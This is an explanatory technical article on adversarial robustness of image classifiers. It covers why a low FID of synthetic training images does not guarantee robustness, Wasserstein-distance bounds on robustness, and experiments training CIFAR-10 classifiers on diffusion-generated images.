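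A is a hundred times as robust as B. At ε = 0.1, A's robust accuracy is 100% and B's is 0%. Both have the same data, so any distance between image sets is the same for both. A network with standard training behaves much like B. It has high clean accuracy, but there is a misclassified input close to nearly every image.

The other counterexample swaps the labels "cat" and "dog" in the CIFAR-10 training set. The images do not change, so the FID between the original and altered sets is exactly zero. A classifier trained on the altered set will label cats as dogs and dogs as cats. Adversarial training does not help, because it only trains the network to predict "dog" throughout the norm ball around a cat. Robust accuracy on these two classes will be close to zero.

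A distance that takes labels into account would detect the swap. The conditional Wasserstein distance compares the images labelled "cat" in one set with those labelled "cat" in the other, and here one of those groups consists of dogs. But even this distance cannot distinguish classifier A from classifier B, because their data have the same labels.

### Attacked images are always close to the originals

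Attacks on a norm ball have a natural measure of closeness, the Wasserstein-∞ distance. It pairs up two distributions like the ordinary Wasserstein distance, but makes the *largest* distance between partners as small as possible instead of the average:

$$W_\infty(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi}\ \sup_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\|x-x'\|$$

Here $\pi$ is a pairing of $P$ with $Q$, and the supremum is the largest distance between paired points, ignoring a set of pairs with probability zero.

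If an attack changes each image by at most ε, every clean image can be paired with an attacked copy no more than ε away. The attacked set is therefore within Wasserstein-∞ distance ε of the clean set, however often the attack fools the classifier. The 1-Wasserstein and 2-Wasserstein distances cannot exceed the Wasserstein-∞ distance, so they are also at most ε.

Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, consider an attacker who replaces the distribution of each class with another within Wasserstein-∞ distance ε. They prove that, for any classifier, this attacker can cause exactly as much loss as one who alters images individually within a norm ball of radius ε. The first attacker can do no more damage than the second because the original and replacement distributions can be paired so that no image moves further than ε, and moving each image to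 its partner is an attack within the norm ball. These attacks all keep the distributions within Wasserstein-∞ distance ε, so closeness in this sense doesn't protect a classifier against them.

Pydi and Jog also show that an attacker with a budget of ε in ordinary Wasserstein distance is at least as strong as one who can move each image by up to ε. The Wasserstein budget limits only the average movement, so the attacker can leave nine out of ten images unchanged and move the tenth by 10ε. A classifier that did well on *every* distribution within this budget would therefore be robust on the norm ball. Measuring the distance to one particular set of images gives no information about the other distributions.

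FID stays small under attack if the feature extractor is smooth enough. An extractor $\phi$ is $K$-Lipschitz if moving an image by some distance never moves its features by more than $K$ times that distance. For attacked copies $x'$ of images $x$, the inequality for paired features then gives

$$\mathrm{FID}\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|_2^2\ \le\ K^2\,\mathbb{E}\|x'-x\|_2^2\ \le\ K^2\varepsilon^2$$

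where ε is the radius of an ℓ2 ball. For the ℓ∞ ball with radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the longest possible change of 1.74 takes its place. The classifier does not appear in this inequality, so the limit is the same at a robust accuracy of 0% and at one of 90%.

The limit is loose for Inception-v3. When Alfarra and colleagues attacked that network on ImageNet, they moved the features by at least 89 units with pixel changes whose Euclidean length was at most 3.9. The network's $K$ is therefore at least about 23, and the inequality would still allow an FID of about 130 for ε = 0.5. Attacks on other classifiers produce much lower FIDs.

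### What closeness does guarantee

The positive result comes from Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*. They measure robustness as an average distance instead of an accuracy. For a classifier $h$, a distribution $D$ of labelled images and a distance $d$ between images,

$$\mathrm{Rob}_d(h,D)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\inf_{h(z)\neq y} d(x,z)\right]$$

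Average robustness is the distance from each image $x$ with label $y$ to the nearest point $z$ that the classifier does not label $y$, averaged over images. An image that the classifier gets wrong counts as 0. In the example with data at ±1, classifier A has an average robustness of 1 and classifier B has 0.01.

Let $D$ be the distribution of real images and $\tilde{D}$ that of synthetic ones, and suppose that each class makes up the same share of both. The theorem states that for every classifier $h$,

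$$\left|\mathrm{Rob}_d(h,\tilde{D})-\mathrm{Rob}_d(h,D)\right|\ \le\ \mathrm{cwd}_d(D,\tilde{D})$$

where $\mathrm{cwd}_d$ is the conditional Wasserstein distance.

The proof needs only the triangle inequality. Take one class $y$ and pair its real images with its synthetic images as cheaply as possible. Let $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ be partners, and let $z$ be the point nearest to $\tilde{x}$ that the classifier does not label $y$. Going from $x$ to $z$ directly is no longer than going through $\tilde{x}$:

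$$d(x,z)\ \le\ d(x,\tilde{x})+d(\tilde{x},z)$$

The point $z$ is also an error for $x$, so the nearest error to $x$ is at most this far away. Averaging over all pairs in the class, and then over classes, gives

$$\mathrm{Rob}_d(h,D)\ \le\ \mathrm{cwd}_d(D,\tilde{D})+\mathrm{Rob}_d(h,\tilde{D})$$

The same inequality holds with real and synthetic images swapped, and the two inequalities together prove the theorem. The argument requires partners to have the same label, because otherwise the classifier's output at a point could be wrong for one partner and right for the other.

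For example, suppose a classifier's average distance to an error is 0.8 on synthetic images and the conditional Wasserstein distance is 0.3. Its average distance on real images must then be between 0.5 and 1.1. If the average distance on synthetic images is 0.2 instead, the average on real images could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5 under the theorem.

The theorem is consistent with both counterexamples. Classifiers A and B have the same data in training and testing, so the conditional Wasserstein distance is zero, and robustness stays at 1 for A and 0.01 for B. Swapping the labels of the data at ±1 makes the conditional Wasserstein distance 2, since each class moves from one point to the other. A classifier with its boundary at 0, trained on the swapped labels, has an average robustness of 1 on the swapped data and 0 on the original, and this difference of 1 is within the limit of 2.

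Sehwag and colleagues use the theorem to analyse a classifier trained only on synthetic images. They start with its average robustness on the training images, then subtract one penalty for moving to new synthetic images and another for moving from synthetic images to real ones. The conditional Wasserstein distance limits only the second penalty. With standard training, the average robustness on the training images is very small, and a better generator does not raise it.

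Adding real images to the training data reduces the bound. If a share $p$ of the training distribution consists of real images, the bound becomes $(1-p)\,\mathrm{cwd}_d(D,\tilde{D})$, because the real images need not move. Sehwag and colleagues remark that $p$ is usually very small. With 50,000 real images and 10 million synthetic ones, it is about 0.5%. However, the bound depends on how much weight each kind of image gets in training. If half of every batch is real, the bound falls by half, however many synthetic images there are.

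Sehwag and colleagues also show that no tighter bound holds for all classifiers and distributions. They move every real image part of the way towards the nearest image that the classifier mislabels, like an attack that stops early, and keep its original label. If every image goes a third of the way, the average robustness falls by a third, and the conditional Wasserstein distance from the original images exactly equals that fall. They leave open whether some training method produces classifiers that lose much less robustness than the bound allows.

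They also tested the bound on artificial data with ten classes, each a Gaussian in 128 dimensions. They trained a small network to be robust on these data, shifted the mean and covariance of each class by various amounts, and measured the network's average robustness again. The change stayed below the conditional 2-Wasserstein distance, which can be calculated exactly for Gaussians and is never smaller than the ordinary distance in the theorem. Since the bound is proved, the experiment is mainly a check on the calculations and does not show how useful the bound is for photographs.

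### From average distance to robust accuracy

Benchmarks report robust accuracy at a fixed perturbation size ε, and the average distance to the nearest error does not determine robust accuracy. Suppose one classifier has its nearest error at distance 0.5 from every image. A second classifier misclassifies half of the images, and its nearest error is at distance 1 from the rest. Both have an average robustness of 0.5, counting misclassified images as distance 0. At ε = 0.4, robust accuracy is 100% for the first classifier and 50% for the second. At ε = 0.6, it is 0% for the first and 50% for the second, so the ranking reverses.

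Robust accuracy can therefore differ greatly between two distributions that are very close. If every synthetic image is 0.51 away from an error and every real image is 0.49 away, a conditional Wasserstein distance of 0.02 is enough to account for that gap, yet robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 is 100% on the synthetic images and 0% on the real ones.

The pairing in the proof does give a statement about robust accuracy if the classifier is robust at a larger radius than necessary. Choose a margin $t$. The average distance between partners is $\mathrm{cwd}_d$, so at most a share $\mathrm{cwd}_d/t$ of the pairs can be further apart than $t$. For all other pairs, a synthetic image that withstands attacks of size $\varepsilon+t$ has a real partner that withstands attacks of size $\varepsilon$. Writing $\mathrm{RA}_\varepsilon$ for robust accuracy at radius ε,

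$$\mathrm{RA}_{\varepsilon}(h,D)\ \ge\ \mathrm{RA}_{\varepsilon+t}(h,\tilde{D})-\frac{\mathrm{cwd}_d(D,\tilde{D})}{t}$$

With a conditional Wasserstein distance of 0.05 and a margin of 0.25, a classifier with 70% robust accuracy at radius 0.75 on synthetic images would have at least 50% at radius 0.5 on real ones. This guarantee requires measuring robust accuracy on the synthetic images first.

### Why a small FID does not satisfy the theorem

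The theorem needs a small conditional Wasserstein distance between the images themselves. A small FID differs from this in four ways.

FID compares the features of images rather than the pixels that an attacker changes. The theorem would therefore need images with similar features to have similar pixels. The Lipschitz inequality shows only the converse, that images with similar pixels have similar features. The requirement fails for the noise images of Alfarra and colleagues, which match real photographs in features but not in pixels.

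The theorem holds for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so it could apply to distances between feature vectors. It would then limit the change in *features* needed to cause an error. This could be informative for a classifier that labels images using those same features. But a different classifier may give different labels to two images with identical Inception features, in which case its feature distance to an error is zero.

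FID also uses only the mean and covariance. Gelbrich proved in 1990 that the FID formula never exceeds the true squared 2-Wasserstein distance. As *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport* (2020) gives the result, for any distributions $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with means $\mu_\alpha, \mu_\beta$ and covariances $\Sigma_\alpha, \Sigma_\beta$,

$$W_2^2\left(\mathcal{N}(\mu_\alpha,\Sigma_\alpha),\,\mathcal{N}(\mu_\beta,\Sigma_\beta)\right)\ \le\ W_2^2(\alpha,\beta)$$

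The left side is the FID formula. The inequality requires only finite variances (*Adapted Optimal Transport between Filtered Gaussian Processes*, 2026). The two sides are equal if both distributions are Gaussian, even with singular covariance matrices (*A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, 2021). They are also equal if one distribution can be turned into the other by a shift and a linear map whose matrix is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues. In general, the gap can be arbitrarily large. For example, stretching the fair coin and the matching normal distribution tenfold leaves their FID at 0 but raises the true squared distance from 0.40 to about 40.

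An upper limit on the Wasserstein distance would be useful for the theorem, but Gelbrich's inequality makes FID a lower limit. Together with the Lipschitz inequality, it gives

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{FID}}}{K}\ \le\ W_2(\text{real images},\ \text{synthetic images})$$

Apart from sampling error, a large FID therefore proves that the image distributions differ, though how much depends on $K$, while a small FID is compatible with any distance between them. Researchers use Gelbrich's formula partly because the exact distance is hard to compute. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), computing the 2-Wasserstein distance is #P-hard even between a continuous distribution and one with only two possible values. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem.

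FID also pools the classes. Pooling can only lower a Wasserstein distance, because images can still be paired within their classes when labels are ignored. In the example with swapped labels at ±1, the pooled distance is 0 and the conditional distance is 2. Less drastic labelling errors, such as a synthetic dog labelled "cat", also add to the conditional distance but leave FID unchanged. Such errors can arise because many generators produce images without labels. Sehwag and colleagues labelled these images with a network that is 99.0% accurate on CIFAR-10's test images.

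Finally, researchers only have samples of the two distributions, which is a much worse problem for Wasserstein distances between the images themselves than for FID. Sehwag and colleagues measured the pixel-space distance from synthetic CIFAR-10 images to their nearest real images, and the averages for seven generators ranged from 9.0 to 10.1. These values are consistent with Euclidean distances on pixel values between 0 and 1. For each generator, the Wasserstein distance between the synthetic images and that finite set of real ones cannot be smaller than the generator's average.

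The customary ℓ2 radius for CIFAR-10 is about 0.5, so a bound of 9 would allow a classifier to lose all its robustness. Much of the distance probably comes from sampling, since 50,000 images leave a 3,072-dimensional space almost empty. The underlying distributions may be much closer, but nobody can measure that closeness directly from the images. Sehwag and colleagues also consider the conditional Wasserstein distance hard to estimate from samples, and rank generators with a substitute called ARC. For photographs, their theorem gives good reason to expect robustness to transfer from close synthetic images, but it does not give a usable bound on how much robustness could be lost.

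### The distance between classes

Wasserstein distances determine one limit on robustness, but the relevant distance is between classes, such as cats and dogs, rather than between real and synthetic images. If a cat image and a dog image are at most 2ε apart, an attacker who can move each by up to ε can move both to their midpoint. The classifier gives that point a single label, so it misclassifies at least one of the two images.

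Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, turned this observation into an exact formula for two equally common classes. Pydi and Jog gave a simpler proof of a similar result. Pair the images of one class with those of the other so that as few pairs as possible are more than 2ε apart, and write $D_\varepsilon$ for the share of such pairs. The lowest error under attack that any classifier can achieve is

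$$R^*_\varepsilon=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[1-D_\varepsilon(p_0,p_1)\right]$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the distributions of the two classes. Suppose that one class consists of images at 0 and 4, and the other of images at 1 and 10. With ε = 0.5, the attacker can make the images at 0 and 1 coincide, but not those at 4 and 10. Half of the pairs remain separate, so the lowest possible error is 25%, or one image in four. With ε = 3, the attacker can make both pairs coincide, and no classifier can do better than guessing.

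Pydi and Jog also derive a weaker bound from ordinary Wasserstein distances:

$$R^*_\varepsilon\ \ge\ \frac{1}{2}\left[1-\left(\frac{W_p(p_0,p_1)}{2\varepsilon}\right)^p\right]$$

The best possible error under attack provably reaches 50% exactly when the Wasserstein-∞ distance between the classes is at most 2ε. If the ordinary Wasserstein distance ($p=1$) between the classes is 0.4 and ε is 0.5, at least 30% of attacked images will fool even the best classifier. A small distance between classes is therefore bad for robustness, while a small distance between real and synthetic images of the same class helps robustness transfer. FID cannot replace the Wasserstein distance in this bound, because the bound requires the classes to be close in pixels and a small FID does not establish that.

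These formulas describe the best possible classifier, and a trained classifier may be far worse. Bhagoji and colleagues analyze two Gaussian classes with opposite means and the same covariance, where a linear classifier is always best. An attacker in the ℓ∞ norm can shift each feature by up to ε. If the features are independent with variance 1, any feature whose mean is smaller than ε in absolute value becomes useless, because the attacker can make its average the same in both classes.

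Suppose that one feature has a mean of ±1 and a hundred others have means of ±0.1, with the sign depending on the class. The table compares the best classifier for unaltered data, which uses all 101 features, with the best one under an attack with ε = 0.1, which uses only the strong feature.

| Classifier | Error without attack | Error under attack, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| all 101 features | 7.9% | 26.2% |
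| strong feature only | 15.9% | 18.4% |

The data are the same in both rows. Together, the weak features are useful when nobody perturbs them, so standard training would use them, and the attacker can then exploit them. Which classifier is better depends on the size of the attack, not only on the distributions.

Bhagoji and colleagues tested whether the distance between classes limits robustness on real images. They took 2,000 training images from each of two classes in CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), found every pair of images from opposite classes at most 2ε apart, and computed the best matching. They then compared the lowest possible error with the error of adversarially trained networks under PGD attack, using the same images and the ℓ2 norm.

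The networks made more errors than necessary, and the gap grew with ε, especially on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 stopped converging beyond a radius of 1.5, although the two classes were still well separated. On MNIST, training did not stop converging until 3.8, even though the classes are closer together. In the ℓ∞ norm, the classes were so far apart that the bounds were of little interest. So at the usual radii, overlap between the classes does not explain why classifiers fail.

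This evidence applies only to the sampled images. With more images, some cat images would lie closer to some horse images, and the lowest possible error would rise. A classifier might also reach the limit on 4,000 images by memorising them. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) extends the theory with bounds that use the geometry of each class in high dimensions.

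### Data from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, prove that if images come from a smooth generator with many random inputs, every classifier is vulnerable to small changes. This contradicts the idea that good generators are associated with robustness.

They assume that a generator $g$ turns a vector $z$ of $d$ independent standard normal numbers into an image $g(z)$. In the simplest case, $g$ is $L$-Lipschitz, so moving $z$ by some distance moves the image by at most $L$ times as much. Let $r(x)$ be the distance from a generated image $x$ to the nearest generated image to which the classifier gives a different label. If the classifier gives no label to more than half of the images, then

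$$\Pr\left(r(x)\le\eta\right)\ \ge\ 1-\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}$$

The proof uses the isoperimetric inequality for high-dimensional Gaussians. If a region contains at least half of a Gaussian's probability, then at least 97.7% lies inside it or within a distance of 2. For any label, say "cat", the generator inputs that do not lead to "cat" form such a region. Most inputs that do lead to "cat" are therefore close to inputs that lead to another label. Because the generator is smooth, the corresponding images are also close.

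With $\eta=2L$, the formula gives at least 83% of images. A typical input has length about $\sqrt{d}$. If typical images also have this length and $L=1$, a change of size $\eta=2$ is a fifth of an image's length for $d=100$ and a fiftieth for $d=10{,}000$.

The result survives if the generator only approximates the real images. When the ordinary Wasserstein distance between generated and real images is at most $\delta$, the average distance from a real image to a change of label grows by at most $\delta$. For ten equally common labels and an $L$-Lipschitz generator, their bound works out at

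$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x)\right]\ \le\ 0.47\,L+\delta$$

Much like the proof of Sehwag and colleagues, this proof pairs real images with generated ones, then moves from a real image to its partner and from there to the nearest point where the label changes. Here, closeness to a smooth generator limits how robust *any* classifier can be on the real images. The bound requires closeness in pixel space, so a small FID does not establish this limit either.

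The premises may not hold for photographs. The bound applies to any way of assigning labels, including human judgement. Fawzi and colleagues therefore conclude that if people are hard to fool with small changes, a smooth generator with a very large number of inputs cannot describe natural images. They also note that a generator with a separate function for each class is not smooth in this sense.

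Their bound would allow a CIFAR-10 classifier about 50 times more robust than the best one they tested. They trained a DCGAN with 100 inputs on CIFAR-10 and estimated its smoothness. The resulting bound implies that for a quarter of the images, a change of at most 10% of a typical image's length alters the label. The corresponding figure was 0.2% for a network with adversarial training and about 0.02% for two networks with standard training. Part of the gap between the bound and these figures may come from a pessimistic estimate of the generator's smoothness.

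*Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) extends the theory to generators with a separate function for each class. Images of different classes then no longer need to come from nearby inputs, and the vulnerability comes instead from the classifier's existing errors. If the inputs whose images are misclassified have some minimum probability, the isoperimetric inequality again implies that many correctly classified inputs are close to them. For example, when ε equals $L$, a classifier with a clean error of at least 5% cannot have a robust accuracy above about 75%.

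Zhang and colleagues estimated this limit for BigGAN images of ten ImageNet classes, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. They assumed a clean error of at least 15%, close to that of the best robust networks. They also trained networks on the generated images using PGD-based adversarial training and TRADES, a variant that balances clean against robust accuracy. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD for three ℓ2 radii.

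| Radius | Theoretical limit | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 83.5% | 67.8% | 68.5% |
| 2.0 | 81.8% | 47.1% | 49.1% |
| 3.0 | 80.0% | 23.4% | 27.8% |

The limit hardly falls as the radius grows, while the networks lose most of their accuracy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the claim that adversarial examples are inevitable does not apply to real image distributions. They estimate the generator's smoothness from random samples, which tends to make $L$ too small. A larger $L$ would raise the limit further, so this error does not weaken their conclusion.

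A high limit on robustness does not prove that any classifier can reach it, so Zhang and colleagues also tested attacks restricted to images the generator can produce. The networks withstood these attacks far better than ordinary ones. According to their theory, some classifier with at least the same clean error could be as robust to ordinary attacks as a given network is to restricted ones. But the restricted attacks are hard to optimise, so the measured robustness to them may be too high.

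## Does training on synthetic images with lower FID make a classifier more robust?

Lower FID usually goes with modestly higher robust accuracy when classifiers are trained adversarially and all the synthetic images come from one generator. The results in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) imply that robust accuracy rises by roughly one percentage point each time FID halves. More images, longer training or a different network can each add several points at the same FID. With standard training, robust accuracy is zero even when the images are real.

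### Real images as a control

The ordinarily trained network on RobustBench is a WideResNet-28-10, a common image classifier with 36 million parameters. It was trained on the real CIFAR-10 photographs, whose FID is zero, and its robust accuracy is 0%. Wang and colleagues adversarially trained a network of almost the same design on real and synthetic images, and its robust accuracy was 67.31%.

Adversarial training on the real photographs alone gave a robust accuracy of only 54.37% in their tests. Adding a million synthetic images raised this to 63.35%, even though their FID of 1.82 is worse than that of the real photographs. The extra images helped because 50,000 photographs are too few for adversarial training. The network learns to resist attacks on the training images, but after a while its robust accuracy on test images starts to fall, which is called robust overfitting. Without synthetic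 images, robust accuracy dropped from 54.37% to 45.29% by the end of training, but with 500,000 or more it hardly dropped.

In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to each other, on different mixes of real and synthetic images. Robust accuracy under 40 steps of PGD was 56.85% with real images only, 73.56% with synthetic images only, and 73.77% with nine synthetic images for each real one. They tested the network as it was at the end of training, so robust overfitting probably accounts for part of the low score with real images.

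### From DDPM to EDM

Before 2023, the best robust classifiers trained without extra real photographs used images from the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM). Wang and colleagues replaced these with images from the elucidating diffusion model (EDM), a newer model that needs only about 20 steps per image. For versions that generate images without being told a class, the published FIDs on CIFAR-10 are 3.17 for DDPM and 1.97 for EDM, although people cannot tell the two sets of images apart. For their main experiments, Wang and colleagues used a class-conditional EDM, which generates an image of a requested class and has an FID of 1.82. They give an FID of 3.28 for the DDPM images that earlier researchers used.

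Wang and colleagues raised the best AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 66.11% to 70.69%, and clean accuracy rose from 88.74% to 93.25%. The earlier network, by Gowal and colleagues, had the same architecture, batch size and number of training epochs, but was trained on 100 million synthetic images, while Wang and colleagues used 50 million.

The table compares the two generators on three data sets. CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 classes, and SVHN has photographs of house numbers. The last three columns give robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

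| Data and norm | FID, DDPM | FID, EDM | 1M DDPM images | 1M EDM images | 50M EDM images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 3.28 | 1.82 | 64.20% | 65.54% | 70.69% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 3.28 | 1.82 | 80.42% | 81.16% | 84.86% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 5.58 | 2.09 | 34.64% | 38.69% | 42.67% |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | 4.89 | 1.39 | 61.09% | 61.85% | 64.01% |

With a million images from each generator, EDM was better by 0.7 to 4.1 points. On the two CIFAR data sets, the networks given a million EDM images trained for only half as many epochs as those given DDPM images, so the comparison may understate EDM's advantage. The runs with 50 million images also trained for longer, so the last column does not measure the effect of image quality alone.

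Across data sets, a larger fall in FID doesn't always come with a larger gain in robust accuracy. FID fell by 72% on SVHN and 63% on CIFAR-100, but robust accuracy rose by less than one percentage point on SVHN and by four on CIFAR-100.

### Changing only the quality of the images

A diffusion model produces worse images when it removes the noise in fewer steps. Wang and colleagues used this to vary FID without changing the generator. They generated images using 5 to 40 steps, selected a million for each setting, and trained a WideResNet-28-10 on each set together with the real images. They did this for EDM with and without class conditioning.

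| Steps | FID, class-conditional | Robust accuracy | FID, unconditional | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 57.78% | 37.78 | 57.19% |
| 10 | 2.477 | 62.81% | 2.637 | 61.92% |
| 15 | 1.848 | 63.24% | 1.998 | 62.31% |
| 20 | 1.824 | 63.35% | 1.963 | 62.45% |
| 40 | 1.883 | 63.03% | 2.011 | 62.24% |

Within each kind of generator, rows with lower FID always have higher robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues also tested 25, 30 and 35 steps, and across all eight settings only near-ties break this pattern. When they repeated one training run five times, robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.12 points, so differences of a tenth of a point could be chance. Results that close together are ordered more regularly than one would expect from this much variation.

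The gain depends more on the proportional fall in FID than on the absolute fall. Lowering FID from 35.54 to 2.477 adds five points, and lowering it from 2.477 to 1.824 adds half a point. Both gains equal 1.2 to 1.3 points per halving of FID. The unconditional generator gives nearly the same rate.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues kept an older diffusion model fixed and changed only the sampler, the procedure that removes the noise. FID fell from 10.06 to 4.03 and then to 2.98, while robust accuracy rose from 60.53% to 61.29% and then to 61.46%. Robust accuracy gained only about half a percentage point per halving of FID, so the rate seen with EDM does not hold in general.

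### Labels and selection

When the two kinds of generator are compared with each other, however, the images with the lower FID give lower robust accuracy. Unconditional images made in 20 steps have an FID of 1.963 and give 62.45% robust accuracy, while class-conditional images made in 10 steps have an FID of 2.477 and give 62.81%.

Labels are the most likely reason. An unconditional generator produces images without labels, so Wang and colleagues used a classifier to assign them. This classifier labels 96.15% of real test images correctly, and presumably makes some mistakes on synthetic ones too. With a class-conditional generator, the requested class serves as the label. FID would not reflect any advantage from better labels.

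Wang and colleagues also selected their images. For each set of a million, they generated five million and kept the 20% of each class on which a classifier was most confident. They computed the reported FIDs on 50,000 generated images, apparently before this selection. The selection probably removed many of the worst images made in five steps, in which case the table understates the harm done by a high FID. Selection cannot explain the record of 70.69%, because they trained that network on all 50 million images.

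Lower FID probably explains only part of the record's 4.58-point gain. FID fell by slightly less than half, from 3.28 to 1.82, and judging by the EDM results, a drop of that size would add about one point. Better labels and small changes to the training recipe may account for some of the rest. The DDPM and EDM images may also differ in ways that FID does not measure. Finally, the tests of image quality used a small network and one million images, and a low FID may matter more for a larger network trained on more images.

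### More images from the same generator

Wang and colleagues trained the small network for a fixed time on different numbers of EDM images to see how much the number matters.

| Synthetic images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 54.37% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% |
| 1 million | 63.35% |
| 10 million | 64.19% |
| 50 million | 64.53% |

The generator is the same in every row with synthetic images, so its FID cannot explain the differences. Gains were small beyond 500,000 images, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the network's limited capacity. Longer training helped more. With 20 million images and a larger batch, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised robust accuracy from 63.69% to 67.31%.

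Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks with various recipes and fitted a model that predicts AutoAttack accuracy from the recipe. The use of synthetic images, the loss function and network size were the most useful predictors. FID was not an input, because every recipe with synthetic images used the same million images. According to a curve fitted to their best results, ten times as much computation multiplies robust accuracy by only about 1.02.

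### A formula that includes FID

Bartoldson and colleagues measured the effects of network size, number of images and FID together. Five of their seven generator settings used EDM with 5, 6, 7, 10 and 20 steps, which gave FIDs of 35.54, 14.26, 6.79, 2.48 and 1.82. The other two used newer methods, PFGM++ and Discriminator Guidance (DG), with FIDs of 1.76 and 1.65. They trained eight networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million images each. The training sets contained no real photographs, and nearly every image appeared only once.

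The networks learned with the TRADES loss, and Bartoldson and colleagues used the same loss to score them on attacked test images:

$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x),y)+\lambda \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\left(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\right)$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss on the clean image $x$. The KL term, weighted here by $\lambda = 5$, measures how much an attack changes the network's class probabilities.

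They define the quality of a training set as 1/FID. With this substitution, their formula for the loss $L$ becomes

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{s}}{D^{\beta}}+E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{r}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The other letters are constants that they estimated from the training runs: $A=6.69$, $B=9.89$, $E=0.48$, $\alpha=0.24$, $\beta=0.23$, $r=0.16$ and $s=-0.28$.

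A larger network would reduce the $A$ term, and more images would reduce the $B$ term. The $E$ term remains however large the network and dataset become, and a higher FID raises it because $r$ is positive. A higher FID also shrinks the $B$ term, since $s$ is negative, so adding high-FID images helps less.

Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss to accuracy with a linear formula, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 $L$, which fits their DG results closely. Putting their constants into both formulas gives the approximate accuracies below under a 40-step PGD attack. Accuracy under this attack is usually about a point higher than under AutoAttack. The two middle columns are for a network of 267 million parameters.

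| FID | 5 million images | 100 million images | Unlimited network size and images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.79 | 59% | 65% | 76% |
| 1.65 | 63% | 71% | 84% |
| 0 | 64% | 74% | 90% |

Reducing FID from 6.79 to 1.65 adds about four points with 5 million images and six with 100 million. This fits Wang and colleagues' results, where EDM's advantage over DDPM was larger when they trained at scale.

The formula also predicted the losses for EDM with six steps and for PFGM++, neither of which Bartoldson and colleagues had used to estimate its constants. This is good evidence that it works between FIDs of about 1.7 and 14. But nearly all of this range comes from running one generator, EDM, with fewer steps. The two other methods differ from the best EDM setting by less than 0.2 in FID, which is too little to test whether the formula holds for unrelated generators.

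### Why the formula fails for poor images

The formula fitted poorly when Bartoldson and colleagues included the images with an FID of 35.54. Networks trained on these stop improving after relatively few images, and then overfit to the generator's faults. The researchers therefore tried another form:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\left(\frac{B}{D}+(Q\cdot\mathrm{FID})^{\kappa/\beta}\right)^{\beta}+E+r\ln(1+\mathrm{FID})$$

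They estimated new values for all the constants. As the number of images grows, $B/D$ shrinks towards zero but the term with $Q$ stays the same, so more images help little once $B/D$ is well below the $Q$ term. With the new constants, the two terms are equal at around 300,000 images for an FID of 35.54, roughly 30 million for 6.79, and more than a billion for 1.65. These numbers are rough, because small changes in the constants move them a lot, but they explain why adding more five-step images already helped little at 5 million, the smallest training set.

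This version fits the results for all seven settings. It agrees with the simpler formula on most practical questions, such as how to divide computing power between a larger network and more images, but it gives lower values when network size and the number of images are unlimited. In that case, it gives about 79% instead of 84% at an FID of 1.65, and about 87% instead of 90% at an FID of zero.

### The 73.71% record

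Bartoldson and colleagues used their formulas to choose more efficient combinations of network size and training set. The formulas implied that Wang and colleagues' network was too large for its number of training images. A network with less than a third as many parameters, trained with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59% under AutoAttack. Another network, trained only on synthetic images, reached 71.7%.

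Their best network reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. It has 366 million parameters and learned from 500 million samples, with one real photograph for every seven synthetic images from a pool of 300 million. The synthetic images came from EDM, PFGM++ and DG and had FIDs of 1.65 to 1.82, at most 0.17 below the 1.82 of Wang and colleagues' images, so most of the three-point improvement must have come from the larger scale and the better choice of sizes.

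### The predicted limit near 90%

According to the simpler formula, robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with an FID of zero and unlimited computing power. This prediction is untested. The lowest FID in the experiments was 1.65, and even a perfect generator would score above zero with 50,000 images because of the small-sample bias. The limit also depends on the formula, since the alternative form gives 87%.

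Bartoldson and colleagues looked for the cause in the attacked images. They showed the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best network to three members of their research group and to GPT-4. Assuming that people would correctly label all the other attacked images, they estimated average human accuracy at 90.46%, very close to the predicted limit.

They judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid, meaning the original label no longer fits. In 39% of these, the attack had added such clear features of another class that most of the people made the same mistake as the network. In the others, it had left no recognisable object. With the invalid images removed, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%.

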